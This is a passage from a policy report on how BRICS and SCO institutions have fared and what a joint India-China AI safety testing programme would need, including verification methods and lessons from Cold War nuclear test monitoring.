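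India shares the goal of wider access to AI. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, and the summit declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) opens by saying that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". Even MK, who wants development to slow down, thinks India must combine restraint with public-interest computing and systems in local languages, because a pause alone would preserve the present hierarchy. India and China disagree mainly about who provides the access and who sets the terms, which is harder to settle through the wording of a declaration.

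### The SCO's rule for going ahead without everyone

The SCO also decides by consensus, but Article 16 of its charter lets members with no interest in a project stay out without preventing the others from going ahead, and join later. China and Kazakhstan could therefore test AI models together even if India declined to test them with Pakistan. A member can also record its disagreement with part of a decision and still let the decision pass.

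This reduces one danger in the previous section's theoretical model, in which a quarrel between any two members ended the whole programme. The SCO's secretariat would also keep the file when the chair changed. At least on paper, the SCO is better equipped for technical work than BRICS.

But the provision covers only members that are uninterested in a project. A member that opposed one could still object when the SCO came to adopt it. India may be the member most likely to stay out. Jiang finds that Russia prefers to pursue technical cooperation through BRICS and the SCO, whereas India focuses on the G20 and UN bodies such as UNESCO. An SCO project without India might produce good tests, but Indian and Chinese engineers would not be running them together.

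The SCO leaders' declaration at Tianjin in September 2025 affirmed that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. India and China can both easily agree to that because it doesn't require either to do anything for the other. The technique that let India sign the Bishkek declaration of 2026 without endorsing the Belt and Road Initiative could also work for a testing project. The declaration would name the states taking part and would not commit the others.

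### WAICO without India

WAICO's founding agreement provides for an organisation with legal status and a permanent seat, which BRICS lacks. Once WAICO has staff in Shanghai, they can continue a project from year to year without waiting for a new chair to revive it. WAICO also deals only with AI, so disagreements about wars are less likely to keep its members from reaching decisions.

India's choices elsewhere suggest why it did not sign. In BRICS it has a veto and takes turns as chair. In WAICO it would be joining an organisation that China proposed and hosts, based on a text that outsiders could not yet read. Both governments also want to speak for developing countries on AI, and each hosts its own event for doing so. Jiang names China's World AI Conference in Shanghai as the only BRICS event comparable in influence to the big Western-led AI summits, then adds India's more recent AI Impact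 Summit. By joining WAICO, India would strengthen China's platform.

Staying out also has disadvantages for India. An organisation's first members usually shape its working rules, and countries that join later have to accept most of them. If WAICO's technical standards spread among African and Asian governments, Indian companies that sell software there may have to meet them anyway. Indian officials may be betting that WAICO will achieve little, but it is too early to judge whether they are right.

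WAICO is also in some tension with the Rio statement. China joined the other BRICS leaders in warning against duplication in AI governance "at all costs", then proposed a new international AI organisation later that month. Beijing could answer that WAICO will fill a gap because existing efforts leave out many poorer countries. The strength of that answer depends largely on whether WAICO does work that no other body is doing. Joint safety testing among developing countries would be a good candidate, but it is not among WAICO's listed functions.

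### What a working mandate would need

As of July 2026, many of the arrangements for AI safety work in BRICS were still only recommendations. Jiang wrote that the members lacked effective institutional arrangements for technical standards, data governance and cybersecurity, and proposed permanent working groups, an information-sharing platform and common guidelines for assessing and certifying the security of AI systems. A "BRICS AI System Security Cooperation Network" would help members with less capacity. Jiang also wanted the members to jointly develop tools for identifying cross-border risks and platforms for responding to emergencies, which comes fairly close to joint evaluation and incident sharing. The report also called for clear milestones "to avoid empty talk".

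Other BRICS channels have focused on applying AI. The *Joint Statement for the BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026* (2026), from the Indian National Science Academy (INSA), covers AI for climate, public health, food and water. According to Sun, a China-BRICS AI Development and Cooperation Center has existed in Shanghai since at least May 2025. China could offer it as a base for testing, but India would then face the same problem as with WAICO, which is that China would be the host.

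Even a well-designed programme would be harder to run because members get their technology from different suppliers. Jiang says that Brazil, South Africa and Egypt are looking for alternatives to Western technology, and that sanctions cut Russia and Iran off from much of it. Some members have advanced American chips under strict security conditions, while others can't legally get them. If a test needed a lot of computing power, the UAE might be able to run it and Iran might not, and the UAE would have to check what its American agreements let it share. Tests that run on modest hardware would avoid most of these problems.

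To start a programme, the leaders would have to settle who takes part, who does the work, who pays, what they must produce and when. They could do this in one paragraph. For instance, they could instruct the AI safety bodies of willing members to test one open-weight model each year by an agreed method and share the results with each other by 30 June, with each country paying its own costs. The instruction would stand until the leaders cancelled it, so no new chair would have to renew it.

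The phrase "those members that wish to take part" copies the SCO's solution for governments that would rather stay out. The date lets everyone see when a result is late. If each country pays for its own testers, the group needs no common budget, which BRICS has no secretariat to manage. Zhang reports that in New Delhi the leaders deplored attempts to undermine global institutions by withholding contributions. Members could not use that tactic against a testing programme with no common fund, although a member could still withhold money from its own testers.

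When it is chair in 2027, China could propose such a paragraph as a document separate from the main declaration. India would probably accept this more readily than a cloud platform, because it would not send Indian users' data to China and India could leave after any round.

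## Which joint bodies of BRICS and the SCO delivered and which stalled

A yearly test for which each country covers its own expenses would be easy to start but might also be easy to neglect. BRICS and the SCO have tried loose arrangements of this kind and have also built bodies with their own budgets and staff.

Five of these bodies make a useful comparison. Four belong to BRICS: a bank that lends for infrastructure, a pool of emergency currency called the Contingent Reserve Arrangement, a vaccine research centre and a shared set of observation satellites. The fifth is the SCO's Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure (RATS), a Tashkent office whose members include both India and Pakistan.

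| Body | Promise | Who pays | Own staff | Decisions | Output | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Development Bank | Loans for infrastructure and sustainable development | Member governments, bond investors and borrowers | 309 | Votes by shareholding | $43.0 billion approved for 139 projects by end-2025 | Delivered |
| Contingent Reserve Arrangement | Up to $100 billion in emergency currency | Central banks, only when a member borrows | None | Consensus on policy, weighted votes on loans | No loans in its first ten years | Untested |
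| Vaccine centre | Joint research and development | Each country's own institutes | None | Consensus | Contacts between institutes | Stalled |
| Satellite constellation | Shared images from existing satellites | Each space agency | None | Consensus | Data exchange, with little public record | Unclear |
| RATS | Shared information on terrorism | The SCO's common budget | A few dozen officials | Consensus | Lists of suspects, meetings, exercises | Active, results hard to verify |

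### The New Development Bank

The New Development Bank opened in Shanghai in 2015. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa each subscribed $10 billion of capital, made up of $2 billion in cash and $8 billion to be paid only if the bank needs it. The promised $8 billion reassures investors who lend to the bank. All five countries have paid their cash share in full, according to the bank's annual report for 2025, *Reflecting on the First Golden Decade* (2026).

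Each founder of the BRICS New Development Bank holds 18.76% of its capital, and newer members hold the rest, although China could easily have bought a much larger stake. Equal stakes address India's worry about relative gains more directly than any declaration could. They also limit the bank's size, because the founders could only put in what South Africa, by far the smallest economy among them, could match.

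Each member's votes are proportional to its shares, and no member has a veto. An ordinary decision needs a simple majority, which takes three founders. India and China together hold about 37.5% of the votes, so they could not force a loan through by themselves. The most important decisions, such as admitting a member, need two-thirds of all votes and the support of four founders, so it takes two founders to block a new member. India can't block a loan to China by objecting, although it could block a paragraph in a BRICS declaration that way.

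India's role in the bank also shows that a Shanghai headquarters does not necessarily deter India from joining. India stayed out of WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, but it helped found the bank, supplied its first president and hosts one of its regional offices. The difference may be that India owns as much of the bank as China does.

The bank's membership is also clear. A country joins only when it deposits a legal document accepting the bank's articles, so the confusion over Saudi Arabia's place in BRICS could not arise there. By the end of 2025, Colombia, Ethiopia and Uruguay had won approval but were not yet members, because they had not deposited the document.

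By the same date the bank had approved $43.0 billion for 139 projects, including about $3.2 billion for 19 projects in 2025. It had paid out only $24.2 billion. Excluding loans that borrowers had cancelled or fully repaid, its portfolio came to 115 projects and $35.6 billion. *Die Neue Entwicklungsbank erweitert ihre Zusammenarbeit* (2026), from China's state radio CRI, puts approvals at 141 projects and $44 billion by the end of June 2026. Uzbekistan joined that month and signed its first loan, for $300 million, in November, according to Xinhua's *New Development Bank signs first loan agreement with Uzbekistan* (2026).

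*Managing Divergence* (Sahai, 2026), an article for Carnegie India, gives almost the same total, $42.9 billion for 139 projects, but dates it to the end of 2022. That date must be wrong, because the New Development Bank's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts only 120 operations, worth $39.0 billion, by the end of 2024. The bank's website also gives the $42.9 billion figure, converted at the exchange rates of 31 December 2025.

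Sahai also calls the bank undercapitalised, with a "modest" capital base of $100 billion, but that figure is the current limit on how much capital the bank may issue. Members have subscribed $53.3 billion and paid in $10.2 billion, which strengthens her complaint.

The New Development Bank's approvals have been fairly steady. Kirton and Larionova (2022), in *The First Fifteen Years of the BRICS*, count 80 projects worth $30 billion by the September 2021 summit, including a $10 billion programme of emergency pandemic lending. Excluding that programme, the bank approved around $3 billion a year both before and after the summit, though exchange-rate changes make the comparison rough.

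The New Development Bank also kept lending when relations between India and China were at their worst. By June 2020, the month of the deadly clash in Ladakh, it had provided $4 billion of emergency finance to China, India, Brazil and South Africa. In 2025 it was still approving loans in rupees and yuan.

The New Development Bank is the best evidence that India and China can sustain a joint institution for years. But its work seldom requires Indian and Chinese engineers to show each other anything sensitive, because a typical project is a road or a water system in one country, and the bank's own employees assess it. A joint AI safety evaluation would require engineers from both countries to share sensitive information in every round.

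### The freeze on lending to Russia

A week after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the New Development Bank stopped new business with Russia, one of its five largest shareholders. Its statement began by citing the "sound banking principles" that the bank's articles require (New Development Bank, 2022). The bank attributed the decision to "unfolding uncertainties and restrictions" (Zhou and Galbraith, Reuters, 4 March 2022).

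The bank had good reason to be careful, because it relies on investors for much of the money it lends. At the end of 2025 it had $21.7 billion of loans and investments outstanding, about twice its paid-in capital, and owed $7.4 billion on dollar bonds. If it had kept lending to a country under heavy Western sanctions, investors might have demanded higher interest or refused to buy its bonds. Brazil, India, China and South Africa would then have paid more for their loans.

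The bank would not finance new Russian projects, but Russia kept its shares, its votes and the bank's regional office. In July 2025, Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, became chair of the board of governors, with India's finance minister as vice-chair.

Moscow has pressed for the lending to resume. In June 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, criticised some of the bank's practices but called it an important institution, according to Sputnik's *俄副外长：金砖国家新开发银行的运作需要适应制裁* (2026). Siluanov had announced a month earlier, according to the same report, that the bank had found a way to resume lending as part of its next strategy. In September the bank's president, Dilma Rousseff, met Putin in New Delhi. She spoke of a "deep injustice" to Russia and thought the bank had found a way to correct it, according to Миронов's *Глава НБР Русефф рассказала, как устранить несправедливость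 банка к РФ* (2026).

BISEP's *BRICS New Development Bank May Resume Lending to Russian Projects*, an English summary of a Russian newspaper article, gives 2027 as a possible date for resuming lending. The date is plausible because the bank's next strategy covers 2027 to 2031. But Sputnik and Миронов's outlet, Vesti, are Russian state media and have reason to present the problem as nearly solved. If lending resumes in 2027, the freeze will have lasted about five years.

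One encouraging sign for AI testing is that the bank cut back its work with one member and carried on with the others. A testing programme could do the same if its rules allowed it to suspend a member from a round without that member's consent. Under a consensus rule, the member could block its own suspension.

Pressure from outside BRICS limited what the New Development Bank could do within the group, and American chip rules might limit an AI testing programme in the same way.

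### Emergency money that nobody has borrowed

BRICS leaders created the Contingent Reserve Arrangement alongside the bank. If a member runs short of foreign currency, it can swap its own money for dollars from the others and reverse the swap later. China pledged $41 billion, Brazil, Russia and India $18 billion each, and South Africa $5 billion. Each central bank keeps its share of the $100 billion in its own reserves until another member asks for it.

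A member can draw only 30% of its limit unless it also has a lending programme with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Without one, India can draw $5.4 billion of its $18 billion. The rule is awkward for governments that want to depend less on the IMF, but the reserve arrangement has no economists of its own to judge whether a borrower can repay, so the members chose, in effect, to rely on the IMF's staff.

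No member drew on the pool in its first ten years, so by a strict reading of the yardstick for delivery, it has stalled. But an emergency fund is meant to go unused when there is no emergency, and it is unknown whether the members would actually send the money. Sahai reports that work on developing the arrangement slowed noticeably during Brazil's year as chair in 2025.

An incident-reporting network could have the same problem. If no reports arrived for two years, outsiders could not tell whether nothing had gone wrong or governments were keeping quiet. Regular drills with invented incidents would at least show whether the channel worked.

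### Vaccines and satellites

South Africa proposed a BRICS vaccine research centre in 2018. According to RIS, a research institute in New Delhi, the proposal moved forward only after COVID-19 struck. The members launched the centre online in March 2022, more than a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines came into use. It links national institutes and has no laboratory of its own. Modern Diplomacy's *The Internal Dilemmas of BRICS* (2025), an opinion article, described it as still "at a networking stage" three years later.

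The centre seems to have lacked a common budget and a task with a deadline for the institutes. Commercial rivalry probably made cooperation harder still. India and China are both large vaccine producers, and a laboratory with a promising vaccine has little reason to share it early with a competitor. AI companies have similar reasons to guard their unreleased models, though not their open-weight ones.

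The satellite agreement required less. The space agencies of the five original members signed it in August 2021, during the standoff that followed the clash in Ladakh. They agreed to share images from their existing satellites and to receive them at ground stations in each country, so nobody had to build a new satellite. Kirton and Larionova list climate research, disaster management and environmental protection among the uses.

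It is remarkable that India and China both signed that year. They could do so partly because each agency chooses which images it supplies, and a picture of a flooded valley reveals few secrets. However, the signing is much easier to confirm than the later exchange of images. There is too little evidence to call the constellation a success until the agencies publish how many images they have requested and received.

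Talks on computer security went less well. In 2019 Russia wanted a single agreement among all BRICS governments on security in information and communications technology, while Brazil preferred separate agreements between pairs of members. Kirton and Larionova report that the members could not agree and decided to keep talking. Computer security is closer to AI safety than the pictures of the ground that BRICS governments were willing to exchange, because an AI incident report may well describe a security weakness that someone could still exploit.

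### The SCO's anti-terrorist office

The SCO's Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure (RATS) is closer to incident sharing than anything BRICS has built. SCO members signed its founding agreement in 2002, and its office began work in Tashkent in 2004. Member governments staff it with their own officials and fund it through the SCO's common budget. It keeps shared lists of suspects and banned organisations, passes information between security services and helps arrange joint exercises.

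The SCO's Regional Anti-Terrorist Structure (RATS) has lasted for more than twenty years, and India and Pakistan have both taken part since they joined the SCO. In May 2022 Pakistani officials came to New Delhi for a RATS meeting, although the two countries had downgraded diplomatic relations three years earlier. In 2025 SCO leaders agreed to set up a broader security centre in Tashkent, which suggests they still find this kind of office useful.

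The office's achievements are much harder to judge. SCO officials have credited it with helping to foil hundreds of plots, but national police forces make the arrests, and outsiders can't check how many depended on information from Tashkent. Each government also decides what information to submit. The members' founding convention covers "terrorism, separatism and extremism", terms broad enough for a government to use against peaceful opponents as well as bombers.

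India and Pakistan disagree most sharply about the attacks that matter most to them. In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and the two fought for four days in May. In June India's defence minister refused to sign a statement by SCO defence ministers because it did not mention the attack. Both countries stayed in RATS, the SCO's counter-terrorism body, but they had not agreed on what happened.

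An AI incident office could end up in the same position. Members might readily report a fraud that an unknown criminal committed with a chatbot. But if India believed a Chinese state agency was behind the fraud, the office would be of little use, because China would dispute the report and no one in the office could overrule China.

### What the compliance scores measure

Scholars who count kept promises give BRICS a much better record. For over a decade, the BRICS Research Group at the University of Toronto worked with a team at RANEPA, a Russian state academy, to check whether members did what their leaders had agreed to at summits. Kirton, who co-directed the Toronto group, and Larionova, who heads the Russian one, report that BRICS leaders made 933 commitments from 2009 to 2021 and that members' average compliance was 77%. India had the highest score, 83%, followed by China with 81%.

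The 77% is an average compliance score, not the share of promises that members kept. Analysts give each member +1 for full compliance with a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or unfinished work, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They average the marks and convert the average S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1). A government that started work on every commitment but finished none would score 50%. The BRICS average of +0.53 is what members would get if they fully kept 53% of their promises and partly kept the rest.

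The teams also assessed only 89 of the 933 commitments. They aim for a representative selection, but their criteria include whether analysts can measure a commitment and whether a government can fulfil it within a year. These criteria make sense for a yearly report, but they tend to exclude the vaguest promises and those that take longest to fulfil. The number of commitments also varies by source. A table by Toronto's G7 Research Group, G20 Research Group and BRICS Research Group lists 46 for the 2010 summit, whereas the Russian team lists 31.

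Compliance varied widely by subject, from 90% on health and 80% on digital technology to 41% on regional security. An AI programme could fall under either digital technology or security. A BRICS workshop on chatbots in schools would be digital cooperation, while a test of whether a model can help to build a weapon would look more like security.

The two teams have worked separately since the 2023 cycle because of what the Russian team calls "legal uncertainties". The Russian team's report, *RANEPA's 2024 BRICS Kazan Final Compliance Report* (Ignatov, Popova and colleagues, 2025), assessed eight of the 250 commitments from the 2024 Kazan summit and found average compliance of 83%. One of the eight was a pledge to encourage policy exchanges and dialogue on AI, partly to reduce risks such as malicious use and loss of privacy. All nine members assessed scored 100% on this pledge.

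To earn full marks, a government had to discuss AI within BRICS, reduce its risks and use it for development. As evidence for India's full mark, Ignatov and colleagues cite a planned AI training centre in the state of Haryana, an agreement with Indonesia to cooperate on AI and other technologies, and a BRICS meeting in March 2025 about industry and national AI systems. None of these clearly reduces a risk from AI, so by their own rule India seems to have earned a 0, or 50%. That score would lower the group's AI score from 100% to 94% and India's overall score from 81% to 75%.

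The bigger weakness is that the scores don't show whether the summit caused anything. Haryana would probably have wanted an AI centre whatever the leaders signed in Kazan. Downs and colleagues raised this objection about treaties, and it applies more strongly to a promise to hold dialogues, which officials can keep by attending a meeting.

### Money, staff and other explanations

The bank is the only one of the five bodies with a clear record of delivery, and it has its own capital and employees. The vaccine centre, which stalled, has neither. Money and staff may explain the difference, though this comparison doesn't prove it.

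Research on larger samples gives this some support. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), Julia Gray classified about 52% of the international economic organisations she studied as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which still operate but make little progress towards their goals. She found that organisations did better when their staff had some autonomy and when they could attract capable people. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra (2021) analysed the survival of about 150 international organisations and found that those with larger secretariats were less likely to die, while flexible treaty rules made no clear difference.

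A secretariat can plausibly have this effect, because its employees keep records, prepare the next meeting, remind ministers of their promises and have jobs to protect. But the cause may also run the other way, because governments spend more on organisations they already value. The founders of the New Development Bank wanted loans badly enough to pay in $10 billion between them. The vaccine centre might still have struggled to get rival producers to share their work even with 300 employees.

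The other three bodies fit the explanation less well. RATS has staff and a budget, which may help explain why it has lasted, but outsiders cannot show that it delivers much. The reserve arrangement has no staff but may still work well in a crisis. The satellite constellation has neither a common fund nor a secretariat, so it is a counterexample if the space agencies are exchanging images regularly. It could operate without a fund or secretariat because the expensive part, the satellites, already existed.

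RIS offers another explanation, that most successful BRICS projects, apart from the bank and the reserve arrangement, had a particular member behind them. This is probably partly true, since somebody has to keep raising a subject at meetings. But RIS's own examples show that one member's backing isn't enough. India proposed a BRICS credit rating agency in 2016 and won an endorsement two years later, but BRICS never created the agency. South Africa's vaccine centre went ahead only after a pandemic began.

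What the bank produces may matter as much as how it is organised. Each member wants loans for itself, and the bank can refuse them to outsiders. Borrowers also pay interest, which helps to cover the bank's costs. By contrast, anyone can use published safety tests, and the tests bring in no income to help cover their costs.

*India's BRICS Challenge*, from the Singapore research institute ISAS, says that beyond the bank, many of the group's initiatives "have remained aspirational". BRICS had almost 60 internal institutions by 2021, according to Kirton and Larionova, so the four examined here are too few to establish why some work and others don't.

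These cases suggest a change to the simplest design for joint testing, in which each country pays only for itself. That design has no common fund or office, so it resembles the vaccine centre more than the bank, although, like the satellite project, it would use things that already exist, in this case open-weight models. A permanent office of a few people could make up for much of the weakness by maintaining the agreed method, collecting the results and reminding governments that were late. RATS shows that India, China and Pakistan will all accept a shared office, even for a sensitive subject.

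Five governments could pay for a modest office of this kind by giving $1 million a year each, which is one two-thousandth of what a founder paid into the bank. The bank's articles allow it to set up special funds, and it already runs one that helps to prepare projects. A separate fund for AI testing might save BRICS from negotiating a new treaty. Iran, Indonesia and Ethiopia, which belong to BRICS but not yet to the bank, would need another way to take part. The bank would also have to consider its bond investors, as it did in 2022, before paying for any work in Russia.

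## What shared safety research reveals, and how rivals check each other's claims

Before India or China paid for a joint testing office, its security officials would want to know what the other side could learn there. Bucknall and colleagues tried to answer that question for rivals in general by judging four areas of safety work against four risks. The work might make AI more capable everywhere, including for dangerous uses, or it might help the rival in particular. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the defences of a power grid. It might also let the rival do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a secret means of access) in shared software.

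| Area of work | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

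### Why some safety work is easier to share

Protocols are written procedures, such as what a developer should check before releasing a powerful model or which events count as an AI incident. They carry little risk because the negotiators mostly write down what they all already know. Bucknall and colleagues worry more about political misuse. Under World Trade Organization rules, countries are supposed to prefer international standards to domestic ones, and China has used this to justify imposing on foreign companies standards that Chinese firms had promoted. The researchers consider such misuse the exception, but an Indian negotiator would probably have it in mind.

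Verification means proving that a claim about a model or its computing power is true without revealing other information. The risk is low because the two sides can agree beforehand which claim to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let foreign aircraft observe their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. But an inspector counting the chips in a data centre also sees its security systems, and a government that helps write the checking software could build in a way to fake its own compliance. Publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws would make such faking harder.

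Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers share. A cluster of chips that two governments buy for safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and connecting it to existing national systems may reveal how those systems work. Software for running tests is much less sensitive. An international network of safety institutes ran a pilot exercise using two published testing platforms, Inspect from Britain's institute and Moonshot from a Singaporean foundation.

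Evaluations are harder to share because good testers try to get the most out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. A team that shares such techniques with a rival may therefore help it build better models. A precise test for a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for, and tests that involve weapons or cyberattacks touch on state secrets.

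The joint evaluations that India and China might run therefore belong to one of the two harder areas. Bucknall and colleagues don't conclude that rivals should avoid them. The risk depends heavily on what is tested, and a test of whether a model produces false or biased content needs no secret knowledge. Tests involving bank fraud in Hindi and Mandarin would be a much safer place to start than tests involving nerve agents.

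These ratings are the considered opinions of 22 authors, mostly at American, British and other Western institutions, and nobody has checked them against a record of actual leaks. The ratings also don't cover the benefits of each area, which the authors left for later research. This omission matters for protocols, which score so well partly because negotiators would tell each other nothing new. Downs and colleagues would call such an agreement shallow.

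### What changes when one partner is far ahead

Bucknall and colleagues study the United States and China. By early 2025 the two governments had done little together on AI, apart from a dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement that November to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their scientists had worked together much more. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of Americans working on AI safety. A joint programme could therefore recruit people who already know each other. India and China probably have far fewer such people, so a programme between them would need more time for engineers to get to know each other.

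The United States and China both have developers near the front of the field, whereas India is well behind China in training large models. If Indian and Chinese testers exchanged their best methods for drawing out a model's abilities, India would probably learn more, so China would bear most of the risk of helping a rival.

A country that is ahead may still choose to share safety technology with a rival. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared their basic design with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too and because engineers could explain the early devices without revealing anything about the weapons. Sharing a fix for a flaw in a Chinese open-weight model would be similar, since the fix would protect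 users in both countries and reveal little about how China trains its next model.

India would be more exposed to the other two risks. Its testers might come to rely on Chinese software, and visiting Chinese engineers might learn how Indian banks or power companies defend themselves. Both risks would be smaller if each side tested open-weight models on its own computers, so Indian officials would have good reason to insist on that.

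India can also offer help in return, by testing models in its languages. Bucknall and colleagues think international cooperation is especially useful for testing models in many languages, because no country has all the speakers it needs. A Chinese laboratory would find it much easier to check whether its model gives dangerous advice in Tamil or Bengali with Indian help. This would make the exchange less one-sided, which should matter to governments that care about relative gains.

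### Proving a claim without giving away the rest

An evaluator might ask what data a developer used to train a model. A verifier has the narrower job of checking whether the developer used the dataset it claims, so the developer has less to reveal.

The simplest tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. If Indian and Chinese testers calculate the same hash from their copies of an open-weight model, they have the same model. They can also use hashes to protect their test results. Each team adds random characters to its results, calculates the hash and sends only that. Once both hashes have arrived, the teams exchange the results, and neither can alter its scores after seeing the other's. The random characters stop a team from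 discovering the other's score early by hashing every plausible one.

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a secret model did what its owner says it did, which a hash can't. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose an inspector can't tell red from green, and you want to convince her that two balls differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so after 20 correct answers she can be confident that the colours differ, though she still doesn't know what they are.

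An AI developer could publish the hash of a secret model and then prove that the model with that hash gave certain answers to a test. Researchers have also experimented with proofs about how a developer trained a model. But producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model does.

Another approach is to have chips, or devices attached to them, record how much computing a developer has used, so that a rival can check a promise not to exceed some limit. The equipment would have to resist tampering by the owners of the building that houses it, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest spot checks on chip shipments as a backup. In April 2025 they described these methods as "nascent". They were even less hopeful about formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification, because existing methods can't handle language models.

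Hashes are ready for use in 2026. Zero-knowledge proofs for large models and tamper-proof records of computing are still mostly at the research stage, and no agreement between rival states depends on them yet.

These methods can verify facts about a model, such as which file it is or how much computing it took, but they can't show that it is safe. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that even someone with full access to a model's parameters may not be able to find out why it gave a particular answer. Trust therefore has to come from the institutions that audit and certify models, and Tran expects countries such as India to gain influence by doing this work between the United States and China. But India can't be the neutral party in its own dealings with China, so the two would need an institution or procedure that both could trust. Other rivals have built these for nuclear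 weapons and materials.

### The nuclear tests of 1988

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both said they were observing the treaty, but they did not ratify it for 16 years. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) traces the long argument over whether either side could measure the other's explosions well enough.

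Each side relied on seismic waves. Analysts averaged the magnitudes recorded at many stations to get M, then calculated the yield q, in kilotons, from the formula M = A + B log q + a correction for the local rock. They took A and B from tests of known size, which for the Americans were mainly their own in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan does, so a Soviet explosion looked larger than an American one of the same size. The Americans had seen the same effect in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in 1965.

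In 1977 a panel of American scientists agreed that estimates of the yields of Soviet nuclear tests were too high. To avoid missing a violation, it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested. Some legal Soviet tests therefore still appeared to exceed the treaty limit, and during the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The two governments had already agreed to remedy this by giving each other the true yields of a few past tests, but only after the treaty was ratified. American senators were reluctant to ratify it because they doubted the measurements.

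President Reagan wanted a different method, called CORRTEX. Workers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. The host country must admit foreign engineers to its nuclear test site. The method also requires great care, because an error of one metre in the distance between the bomb and the cable can change the result by about 50 kilotons.

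This became politically possible only after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. At a summit in December 1987, the two governments agreed to measure one explosion in each country together. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories had worked together. A caption in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* states that the US Air Force loaded 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of CORRTEX equipment for the flight to Kazakhstan. The Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* puts the cost of the Nevada test at $25 million.

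Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the nuclear test of 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, for the one on 14 September. In the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project's *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), an American official who had taken part in the negotiations recalled intelligence agents in both delegations and tension among the Nevada workers. Both governments accepted the risk of spying, presumably because visitors could learn little about how the bomb worked from measuring its yield.

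Washington also hoped the experiment would lead Moscow to accept routine use of its preferred method, CORRTEX, according to a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988). The Nevada result was therefore embarrassing. CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. The Soviet news agency TASS gladly reported that the Americans' own method had shown a "violation". There was probably no violation, since CORRTEX had a stated error of about 30% and its highest estimate was only 16% above the Soviet one.

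The experiment ended the deadlock. The two sides negotiated new checks, including on-site inspection of planned tests above 35 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), and the US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. But the Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test a month later, so American inspectors had nothing to measure there. The experiment settled a technical argument, but it consisted of only two explosions in one summer and does not count as a programme that delivered results.

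A less famous but longer-lasting project began in 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. American universities and the US Geological Survey followed with a larger network. By 1993 it had eleven stations running across the former Soviet Union, and a similar number in the United States were sending data to Russia. Scientists had begun this work before their governments were ready, and it continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

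Van der Vink and Paine believe the Reagan and Bush administrations exaggerated the weakness of seismic measurement to delay a complete ban on testing. Van der Vink worked for the universities' seismic consortium and Paine for the environmental group, so neither was a neutral judge. But the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment agreed with them on the technical point in 1988, finding that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic methods. An official who dislikes a joint AI programme could stall it in the same way, by repeatedly asking for a better test. India and China would do well to agree on an acceptable level of error before either has a result to dispute.

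### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil have checked each other for much longer. In the 1970s both had military governments and nuclear programmes, both refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and each wondered whether the other wanted a bomb. Since 1991 they have had a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

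The idea was much older than the agency. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of the agency's origins, describes how the American congressman Paul Findley proposed mutual inspections in 1977. Argentine diplomats liked the plan, but Brazilian officials dismissed it as one citizen's initiative. Brazil's president had noted in 1974 that nuclear cooperation would have to wait until the two countries settled their other disputes, especially the one over the Itaipu dam. Argentina feared that the dam would take water from a power station it planned downstream.

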